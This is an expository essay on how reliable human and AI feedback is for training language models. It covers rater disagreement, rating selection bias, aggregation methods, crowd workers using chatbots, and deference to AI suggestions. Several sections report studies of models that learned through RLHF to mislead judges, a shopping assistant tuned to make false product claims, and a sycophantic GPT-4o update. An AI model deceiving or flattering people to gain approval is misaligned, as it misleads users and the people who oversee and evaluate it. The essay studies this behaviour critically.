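| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Physicians apparently agree fairly well on how to answer when the medicine is uncertain, perhaps because they all want the uncertainty stated. They agree less on how to handle an incomplete question. If someone writes only that they have a headache, one physician may want the model to ask about other symptoms first, while another may accept general advice. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Incomplete questions may also have had criteria that were harder to apply,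 and the comparison does not seem to adjust for this.

Some physicians might also have judged the same case differently a second time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had diagnosed as borderline and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from this kind of inconsistency.

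### Approval can rise without correctness

If raters miss errors, training on their approval can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and a rater approves 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. She then approves 65% of the answers overall.

Training could raise the rater's approval rate in two ways. If the model becomes correct 60% of the time, her approval rises to 70%. If the model stays correct half of the time but its wrong answers become persuasive enough that she approves 65% of them, her approval rises to 77.5%. The training algorithm uses only her approval, so it favours the second change. With a rater who could always recognise a wrong answer, only the first way would work.

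Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote short programs. After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted on the reading questions rose from 41–47% to 65–70%, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

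These judges knew a good deal about the tasks but had little time. The 35 people who judged the reading questions were experienced readers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. The ten who judged programs studied computer science or electronic engineering and knew the programming language well. The reading passages averaged about 3,700 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, but the judges had three minutes. The right answers came from panels of readers with no time limit.

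The programmers had ten minutes and relied on quick checks, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark (0.59) than with whether it was fully correct (0.49). Experts without time to use their knowledge may therefore miss the same errors as laypeople.

### A later test of this result

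*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) re-examined the experiment and found serious problems in the training. The software had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward model did not receive the passage at all, so it could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it against the passage.

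The researchers then repeated the training for one of the two reading set-ups, this time supplying the full passages and using a newer language model that reasoned step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had shown no improvement. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passages.

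Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human judges, so a model that is right 72% of the time might still argue more persuasively than before when it is wrong. They also left the programming task mostly unexamined, although they found that the software had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. Their results make it doubtful that ordinary RLHF has an effect as large as Wen and colleagues reported. The results also fit the arithmetic above, because the model improved once its training could reward correct answers.

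The same risk appears when the goal is to please a customer. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a language model that helped shoppers choose a product and had some information the shoppers could not see. They compared the model before and after it was tuned for the shopper's immediate satisfaction. When it had no information about the feature the shopper wanted, it claimed that the product had that feature in 21% of cases before tuning and 85% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 12% to 68%.

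A shopper is pleased to hear that the cheapest camera has everything she asked for, and finds out that this is false only after she has bought it. If she rates the conversation when it ends, her rating can't reflect what she learns later. Paying closer attention might not help raters much either. When Liang and colleagues asked people to identify misleading language such as empty rhetoric and half-truths, they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18).

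### Cobot, a program that its users trained

Developers can also collect feedback from the people who use a system, which costs less than hiring raters. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) tried this early on, in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*. Their program, Cobot, took part in LambdaMOO, an online community where people talked through text. Cobot could start a topic of conversation, introduce two people or comment on what was going on, and anyone present could reward or punish it.

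Most people gave little feedback, while a few gave a great deal. Cobot learned clear preferences for some of these active users, but others had no strong preferences. The average reward also fell over time. A fall would usually mean that a program was getting worse, but Isbell and colleagues thought average reward was a poor measure of progress, because people may tire of something they once enjoyed or stop praising what they have already taught. Trainers of virtual dogs also praised good behaviour less as it became routine.

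Cobot's users were all training the same program, so the developers had to decide whose wishes should count. If three people enjoy Cobot's introductions and a fourth punishes it for every one, simply adding up the feedback may favour the fourth person just because she responds more often.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback became a much larger problem when OpenAI used it to train GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

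In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, though each had looked useful on its own, had together weakened the main reward that limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

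The testers had noticed something that the ratings did not show. OpenAI did not publish how many testers noticed it or how often such warnings turn out to be wrong, so this doesn't show that experts are always better at detecting flattery. The update also contained several changes, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

People who rate other people's conversations also favour agreeable replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses three language models to grade preferred and rejected replies from several preference datasets. All three rated the preferred replies as more agreeable in every dataset. The share of replies flagged for inappropriate agreement ranged from 31% to 42% across the models, so the size of this bias is less certain than its direction.

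Users may favor flattering answers more than paid raters do, because the flattery is aimed at them. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led real products to mislead people, but doubt that experiments have shown the same for standard training with paid raters.

### Who leaves a rating?

Paid raters judge whatever they are given, but users choose whether to rate a response. Those who do may feel more strongly, have more time or use the chatbot more than those who don't, so their ratings can mislead developers even if everyone answers honestly.

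Suppose a developer tests two versions of a chatbot, each on 1,000 people. More people like the plain version, but those who like the flattering version are more enthusiastic and so more likely to rate it.

| | Plain version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| People who like it | 700 | 600 |
| Thumbs-up | 14 (2% of those who like it) | 60 (10% of those who like it) |
| Thumbs-down | 12 (4% of the others) | 8 (2% of the others) |
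| Positive share of ratings | 54% | 88% |

The developer would choose the flattering version, even though fewer people like it. Testing each version on a million people would give the same percentages, because the error comes from who responds.

It is hard to know why a user didn't rate a reply. Some users are satisfied, some didn't notice the rating buttons, and some disliked the reply so much that they closed the page. I-SABL could infer what a trainer's silence meant from her other responses, but a chatbot developer often has at most one rating from each person and no independent way to tell whether the reply was good.

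Websites that ask users to compare two models avoid some of these problems, because visitors go there to judge. But visitors still decide for themselves whether to take part. Wen and colleagues point out that they are often anonymous and untrained, and may spend only a minute or so on a comparison. That may be long enough to decide which reply is more pleasant to read, but not to check a program or a medical claim.

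### Differences between communities

Even a random sample of users would not settle every question, because people in different places can want different things. In PRISM, the dataset with participants from 75 countries, Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of language models depended partly on whose scores they counted. These differences can't all be attributed to taste, since participants chose what to talk about. Two groups might rank the models differently because one asked about politics and the other about recipes.

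*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on how people label data for machine learning. It cites findings that people are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, and that men's ratings of how safe a street feels don't reflect the risks that women perceive. More careful instructions would not remove these differences, because they come from people's different experiences.

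People can also differ in taste without belonging to different communities. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of stories by language models and agreed only weakly. Their written explanations suggest that they noticed the same features but valued them differently. Some cared more about a clear narrative and others about emotional immediacy, so using more careful readers would not remove the disagreement.

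The way raters are paid can hide these differences. Crowd workers have told researchers that they avoid giving their own opinion because a client may refuse to pay for an answer that departs from the instructions. If so, high agreement may show only that workers have guessed what the client wants. Munir and colleagues therefore argue that developers should treat disagreement as information. Some disagreement is informative, but raters who contradict their own earlier scores are not expressing a cultural difference.

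### Aggressive posts in Chicago

A study by Patton and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether judges disagree because of errors, different knowledge or different values. They had students and community members label Twitter posts from vulnerable groups in Chicago. According to Munir and colleagues, the community members labelled more of the posts as aggressive.

The students may have lacked the context to judge some posts. A post that names a street corner or quotes a song might read as a threat only to someone who knows about a local feud. If they did lack that context, the community members' labels are more accurate.

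Munir and colleagues give another explanation, which is that community members flagged more posts because they wanted to protect their neighbours. This would be a difference in values, since the two groups could agree on what a post probably meant and still label it differently. Suppose both think that there is a 30% chance that a post is a real threat. A student who considers a missed threat and a false alarm equally bad will flag a post only if the chance is above 50%. A community member who considers a missed threat nine times as bad will flag anything above 10%, because

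chance of a threat × 9 > chance of no threat × 1

whenever the chance of a threat is greater than one in ten. She flags the post, he doesn't, and neither has made a mistake about it.

Munir and colleagues also write that the students "underestimated" aggression, which assumes that the community members were right. We can't tell that from the number of flags, because someone who flags every post will catch every threat but also raise many false alarms. Community members can misjudge a post too, for example if they know the writer and expect the worst of him.

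Researchers could separate these explanations by telling the students what the local references mean and asking them to label the posts again. If the students then flag the same posts as the community members, their earlier labels differed because they didn't know the references. If they accept the explanation but still flag fewer posts, the groups probably differ in how they weigh a missed threat against a false alarm. Asking the writers what they meant, or checking what happened next, could show where either group was wrong.

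If the students lacked knowledge, their labels are worse and the developer should prefer the community's. If the groups differ in values, choosing either group's labels builds that group's priorities into the system. Even then, there is an argument for choosing the community's labels, because its members would suffer most from a missed threat or from a false alarm that brought the police to a teenager's door.

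### Which questions can each group settle?

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers should decide what a rater's judgment is for before they choose the raters. A rater may stand in for the developers, who don't have time to judge everything themselves. She may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or she may have the authority to decide, as a member of a group that represents the public. The table applies these three roles to four of Coyne's examples.

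| Question | Whose judgment Coyne recommends | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is this dose of a drug correct? | People with relevant knowledge | The answer is a fact |
| Are these song lyrics offensive? | A sample of the community | The answer depends on the community's standards |
| Should the model take a position on a political controversy? | A representative group whose decision is binding | Reasonable people disagree, and the decision affects everyone |
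| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The developers, perhaps with evidence from users | It is their product, and no answer is objectively right |

Developers can usefully check raters by how often they agree when a question has a factual answer, but it makes little sense to reject people for disagreeing when the aim is to learn how opinions vary. Coyne says OpenAI screened applicants for an RLHF project in 2022 partly by whether they agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. Such a test finds people who can apply the company's standards, but it would be a bad way to learn what a community considers offensive, because it removes people who disagree with the researchers.

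Coyne's third example is the most debatable. He would let a representative group decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 American presidential election, because he considers refusing to answer a political choice, even though he accepts that the question has a factual answer. But a panel with that power could vote to keep a model from stating an established fact, and anyone who accepts his argument has to accept that risk.

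Many replies raise several of these questions at once. When someone in distress asks for advice, that person can say whether the reply was comforting, a therapist can say whether it reinforced a harmful belief, and someone from the same community may be the only one to notice that a phrase was misunderstood. A rater who only picks the better of two replies has to weigh all of these without showing how. Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate judgments for separate qualities, though he acknowledges that developers must then decide how much each one counts.

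Even a question for experts can contain a value judgment. Physicians disagreed in about 26% of the HealthBench cases on emergency referrals. They can estimate the chance that a patient's chest pain is a heart attack, but they can't determine from medical training alone how many unnecessary hospital trips are worth making to catch one more heart attack. The patients who would make those trips have a claim to be asked.

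## What makes a group's feedback more dependable?

A group's feedback is more dependable when developers screen raters, combine several people's judgments and design the task better. In one experiment that tested precise instructions and a bonus, the instructions improved accuracy more. Screening raters and combining judgments mostly remove carelessness and random errors, but do little about mistakes that many raters share. Chatbots have made shared mistakes more likely, because raters may copy a chatbot's answer or accept one that appears on their screen.

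### Choosing raters

Developers use four main checks, and each detects a different kind of unreliability.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification test before the work | Lack of skill or knowledge | Carelessness later on |
| Attention check ("choose the third option") | Not reading | Misunderstanding and bias |
| Test items with known answers, hidden among the real ones | Errors of the kinds the items cover | Every other kind of error |
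| Repeated items | Random clicking and unstable opinions | A mistake the rater always makes |

A rater who always picks the longer answer would pass an attention check and make the same choices if asked again. Only test items where the shorter answer is better would reveal her bias. But test items need a right answer, so they can't check opinions about which of two good poems is better.

Short tests also reject useful raters. Suppose a test has ten comparisons and the pass mark is eight. Someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of passing, and a rater who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance. A rater who is right 75% of the time has only a 53% chance, although the combined judgments of a few such raters can be very accurate.

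Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, recommend that raters pass a set of test items before they start and that developers monitor agreement during the work. They say developers more commonly hand out written instructions and check quality at the end. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, suggest recruiting broadly for a first study and inviting back only the people who gave good data. This adds a round of payments, and the people who return may no longer resemble the population the developer wanted to hear from.

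The choice of recruitment platform may matter more than any single check. Andrew Gordon and colleagues compared 5,200 survey respondents from 10 platforms in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Direct panels, which recruit their own participants, gave better data on nearly every measure than marketplaces, which pool participants from several suppliers. The direct panels cost more per answer but less per usable answer. For example, if answers cost $1.00 each and 80% are usable, each usable answer costs $1.25. If answers cost $0.60 each and 40% are usable, each usable answer costs $1.50.

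This study measured survey answers, which may not predict how well people compare a chatbot's replies. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors.

### Combining several raters

If each rater is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three raters is right 84% of the time, and a vote of five is right 90% of the time. With 21 raters, the vote is right more than 99% of the time. The first few raters therefore bring most of the benefit, though each additional rater costs the same.

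The result changes if some items mislead every rater. Suppose one item in ten does, and each rater is still right 75% of the time overall. A majority of three is then right 83% of the time and a majority of five 87%, which is hard to tell apart from the first case. But adding more raters can't raise accuracy above 90%, because they all vote for the wrong answer on the misleading items.

A majority vote also gives careful and careless raters the same weight. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that uses the pattern of disagreements to estimate each rater's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each judge the same 100 pairs of answers.

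| Who disagreed with the other two | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 44 |
| Cal | 30 |
| Ben | 14 |
| Ann | 12 |

The method can start by assuming that the majority is always right. Ann was in the majority on 88 pairs, Ben on 86 and Cal on 70, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 88%, 86% and 70%.

The method then uses these estimates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right. When Ann disagrees with the other two, her odds of being right, based on her accuracy alone, are 0.88/0.12, or 7.3. Ben's odds are 6.1 and Cal's are 2.3, and their product is about 14.3. Ann's chance of being right is therefore 7.3 / (7.3 + 14.3), or 34%. She gets credit for about a third of a correct answer on each of these pairs. The method then re-estimates everybody's accuracy and repeats the two steps.

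The estimates settle at 90% for Ann, 80% for Ben and 60% for Cal. At those values, Ann is right in 60% of the cases where she disagrees with both of the others, so the method uses her answer. If the raters' errors are independent, the majority vote is right on 88% of pairs and the weighted verdict on 90%. The full method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of answer, so it can correct for a rater who often calls harmless replies harmful but rarely makes the opposite mistake.

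The method fails when raters share a bias. If Ben and Cal always choose the longer answer, they agree on every pair, so the method would rate them as almost perfect. If the longer answer is right only half the time, the method would also rate Ann as guessing. A few test items with known answers would reveal the problem.

### When the minority is right

Eckman and colleagues give the example of anti-gay tweets that a straight majority might rate as safe. Suppose only one rater in ten recognises a coded insult, and the developer picks raters at random. A majority vote among three raters will flag the insult about 3% of the time, and a vote among five less than 1%, so adding raters makes the result worse in this case.

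Survey researchers correct unrepresentative samples by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, and Eckman and colleagues describe a version for ratings that duplicates those groups' labels. This restores each group's proper share of the vote, but a group that makes up 10% of the population would still be outvoted. The developer has to keep the minority's answers separate or ask people who are likely to recognise the insult.

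### Clearer instructions

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) applies the legal distinction between rules and standards to labelling instructions. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard, which leaves the driver to decide what counts as excessive. The researchers gave each of 307 people rules, incomplete rules or standards for labelling images. They also offered some people in each group £3 for higher accuracy, on top of a base payment of £4.50.

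People with clear rules were 14% more accurate than people with vague standards, while the bonus improved accuracy by 3%. The group with both rules and the bonus was the most accurate, at about 87%. People also found rules more helpful than standards, and reported trouble with 22% fewer images when given rules.

The best group took 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than the group with standards and no bonus. That would add a little over two hours of work for 10,000 images. Even when they counted labour time, Laux and colleagues found that rules raised accuracy more cheaply than the bonus did. But someone has to write the rules first, which is easier for images of a few known types than for every answer a chatbot might give.

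Even the layout of the screen affects the labels people give. In an experiment reported by Eckman and colleagues, people labelled tweets using five screen designs. Depending on the design, they labelled 52% to 59% of tweets as offensive and 27% to 34% as hate speech. The accuracy of programs trained on these labels also varied, from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech. Beck (2025) says in *Improving Annotation Quality* that one important difference between the designs was whether both questions appeared on one screen or on two.

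Beck also found that people became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as the session went on. Eckman and colleagues recommend showing items to each rater in a different random order. That way, the same tweets aren't always rated late in the session, though raters still become more lenient on average.

### Comparisons, ties and "cannot tell"

Asking for comparisons instead of scores did not clearly improve agreement among the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study. The answer options on the form may matter. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. He calls designing these forms more of an art than a science, because researchers have not thoroughly studied how small changes affect people's behaviour.

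Forcing raters to choose can hide how many have no preference. Suppose that out of 100 raters, 45 prefer answer A, 15 prefer B and 40 can't tell. If those 40 have to choose and guess, the result will be about 65 to 35. With a "cannot tell" button, it would be 45 to 15, and the developer would also know that 40 raters had no preference. In the Bradley-Terry formula, A's lead over B is about 0.6 points in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

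People who could judge two long answers might also press a "cannot tell" button to avoid reading them. Developers can discourage this by asking for a short reason, but then people who really can't tell have to do more work than people who guess. The simulated teachers that did well by skipping uninformative questions never skipped one to save effort, so their results don't account for this problem.

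### Teaching raters what the program assumes

A program can misinterpret a careful rater's feedback if it uses a different definition of "better" from hers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to express their preferences in the way the program assumes they do.

They used a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Suppose two clips each start with the vehicle five moves from the goal. In one, it makes three moves away and picks up a coin. In the other, it makes three moves towards the goal and finds no coins.

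| | Away, one coin | Towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Points collected in the clip | −2 | −3 |
| Points still available afterwards | 42 | 48 |
| Total | 40 | 45 |
| Shortfall from the best possible total (45) | 5 | 0 |

Most learning programs assume that people prefer the first clip because it collects more points. A person who judges the quality of the decisions will choose the second, because its shortfall, known as regret, is smaller. The program may then wrongly infer that she dislikes coins.

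The researchers tried three remedies. Showing people the calculated points or regret for each clip brought their choices close to the program's assumption. But this method requires knowing the correct rewards in advance, and a developer who knew them would not need feedback. Teaching people to judge in a particular way also worked well on the task they practised, but when they were asked to apply the lesson to a new task, their choices no longer followed the assumption, perhaps because the training had tired them. Changing only the wording of the question takes almost no effort, but it had a clear effect only for some assumptions and settings.

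Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect this problem to matter most when an agent takes many steps. Most RLHF for language models treats a whole answer as one step, which makes the different assumptions largely equivalent. Developers could also change the program instead of changing how people give feedback, as was done with COACH.

### Pay and working conditions

Bonuses have had small or inconsistent effects. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues paid 2,784 crowd workers £1.95 each to check figures from company reports, and offered half of them another £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate tenth. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

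The bonus may have been too small, since a worker with an average chance of winning could expect only about 8p from it. Laux and colleagues offered £3 and found a modest improvement. A bonus also can't supply knowledge that people lack, and Beck and colleagues think their workers may already have been doing their best. The earlier studies they review had mixed results on bonuses and found that higher fixed pay doesn't consistently improve quality.

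Working conditions are harder to study because employers change several at once. In the study by Rosenthal and colleagues, IBM staff wrote better conversations than a vendor's workers and spent more time on each task. The staff's hourly pay or direct contact with the researchers could explain both results.

### Raters who use chatbots

Crowd workers began using chatbots soon after the tools became widely available. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. A follow-up on Prolific in July 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found that about a third of workers used one.

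The follow-up also tested ways to prevent chatbot use. With no restrictions, estimated use was 28%. When the researchers told workers directly not to use chatbots and showed the abstract as an image that they could not copy, estimated use fell to 16%. Among summaries that appeared to be human-written, those by workers who had received the direct request left out more of the essential keywords. Asking workers afterwards was an unreliable check, because only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of chatbot use admitted it.

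*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the keys that 928 Prolific participants pressed in mid-2025 with the text they submitted. About 9% submitted answers they had apparently not typed, despite measures to deter them. Chatbot use hasn't necessarily fallen from the earlier estimate of a third, because the tasks and detection methods were different.

The suspected cheats did better than other participants, by up to one and a half standard deviations, so a developer who selects raters by their performance on test items could end up favouring people who use chatbots. Recording keystrokes would not help much to detect chatbot use when raters compare answers, since a rater can ask a chatbot which answer is better and click on it.

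Programs can also take part without a person involved. In the study of 10 platforms, Gordon and colleagues detected such programs in 11% to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer elsewhere. Most resembled old-fashioned scripted bots that give poor answers. In earlier trials, the detector identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch. But Prolific has not let outside researchers test the detector. Political scientist Sean Westwood, who had earlier shown that AI can complete surveys undetected, objects that nobody can verify the results.

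Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a method for multiple-choice work, where there is no text to examine. The developer puts the same questions to a chatbot and groups the questions by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, a worker's score is how often she agrees with another worker on the same question, minus how often her answer to one question matches the other worker's answer to a different question.

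Suppose that honest workers call 70% of the comments the chatbot labels toxic toxic as well, and that two honest workers agree on the same comment 80% of the time. Their labels for two different comments from this group will match 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of the time. Each worker's score is the difference, 22 points. A worker who copies the chatbot calls all of these comments toxic, so she matches an honest colleague 70% of the time whether the comments are the same or different, and her score is zero.

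This method works best when the developer and the cheats use the same chatbot. In tests on mixed crowds with simulated cheats, it was the most robust of the methods compared. It is much weaker against someone who forms her own opinion and then decides, case by case, whether to replace it with the chatbot's.

### Raters who accept an AI's suggestions

Developers sometimes try to save time by showing raters an AI's answer and asking them to correct it. Beck and colleagues showed workers a table of a company's greenhouse gas emissions and a figure described as correct "according to the AI". The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted several kinds of error.

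| Error | How often workers caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Figure that broke the written definitions | 31% |

Workers evidently had more trouble with errors they could catch only by understanding the definitions. Some of this trouble may have come from the difficulty of the task rather than from deference to the suggestions. One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the accounting rules, and only 21% of workers accepted it. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused.

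People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This is better evidence of deference, but fewer than half of the workers had answered the questions about AI, and attitudes to AI may correlate with other traits that affect accuracy.

Beck and colleagues also required some workers to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. These workers missed more errors than the others, probably because accepting a figure was less work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66%). A developer who cares most about catching errors should therefore make it as easy to reject a suggestion as to accept it.

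In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowd workers to label quotes from community discussions, mostly about COVID-19 vaccination, with themes such as "mistrust" or "family and friends". Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4, while one group saw no suggestions. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

A majority of workers confirmed only 40% of GPT-4's labels when they didn't see them, but 81% to 87% when they did, depending on how the screen presented the labels. All five workers confirmed 8% of the labels without seeing them and up to 38% when they saw them, so anyone who judged quality by agreement would have considered the suggestions very successful. Workers who saw the labels also felt more confident, but they didn't work any faster.

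The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. Workers found only four quotes in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data when they labelled without help, but 19 when they saw the suggestions. They may have been right to accept some suggestions, since it is easy to overlook one of 20 possible labels. But labels made with the AI's help can't fairly test the AI. GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 although the model had not changed.

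The researchers included test questions to check that workers understood the task. The failure rate was 11.6% overall and did not differ significantly between the groups with and without suggestions, so these questions did not detect the workers' reliance on AI. A safer design is to have people judge first and see the AI's answer afterwards, if at all. Developers would have lost no time with this design in this experiment.

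### Can AI raters replace people?

Many developers have a language model judge the answers instead of human raters. Lambert says that new projects often do this because human comparisons are expensive and difficult to collect, and that nobody outside the leading companies knows how those companies divide the work between people and AI. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) describes an early test in which GPT-3.5 labelled text better than hired annotators in four of five kinds of task, at about a twentieth of the cost.

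AI raters agree with people best when the task has clear criteria. On HealthBench, which has written criteria, GPT-4.1 matched physicians about as well as physicians matched each other. Results are mixed on more subjective tasks, such as recognising hate speech or sarcasm. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites findings that small changes to the instructions can change a model's labels, and that models often rely on superficial cues and miss context.

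*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes a stricter test than comparing a model's answers with a single answer key. The developer replaces one member of a group of raters with the model and checks that the group's agreement changes by no more than a small margin. A model that passes behaves like another member of the group, including by sharing the group's mistakes. If all the raters prefer longer answers, a model with the same preference will also pass.

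AI raters share some human errors. Eckman and colleagues list tendencies to agree with statements, give socially acceptable answers and prefer the first option. Developers can detect a preference for the first option, in people or AI, by showing each pair of options in both orders. The other two tendencies are harder to detect because the people checking the AI rater may also approve of agreeable or socially acceptable answers.

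AI raters may also share the same mistakes. Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama, a model from Meta, had an F1 score of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, compared with 0.44 against those of unaided workers. A vote among several models may therefore correct fewer errors than a vote among the same number of people, although two models could also agree because both are right.

Combining AI with people can work well when the AI can identify the hard cases. Beck found that this greatly reduced the need for experts in labelling satellite images, especially when the developers used the model's own reports of its uncertainty. But *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* points out that such reports can be unreliable. If a model is confident but wrong, its mistake won't be flagged for a person to check.

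Developers don't need human raters when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. They still need human judgments to learn what people want, especially people whose views differ from the majority's, and to test whether an AI rater is right. Suppose an AI rater has judged 10,000 pairs of answers. The developer could have people judge a random 400 of those pairs without seeing the AI's verdicts. If they disagree with the AI on 60, experts could decide who was right on each. But the people and the AI may have made the same mistake on some of the other 340, so the experts need to examine some of those too.
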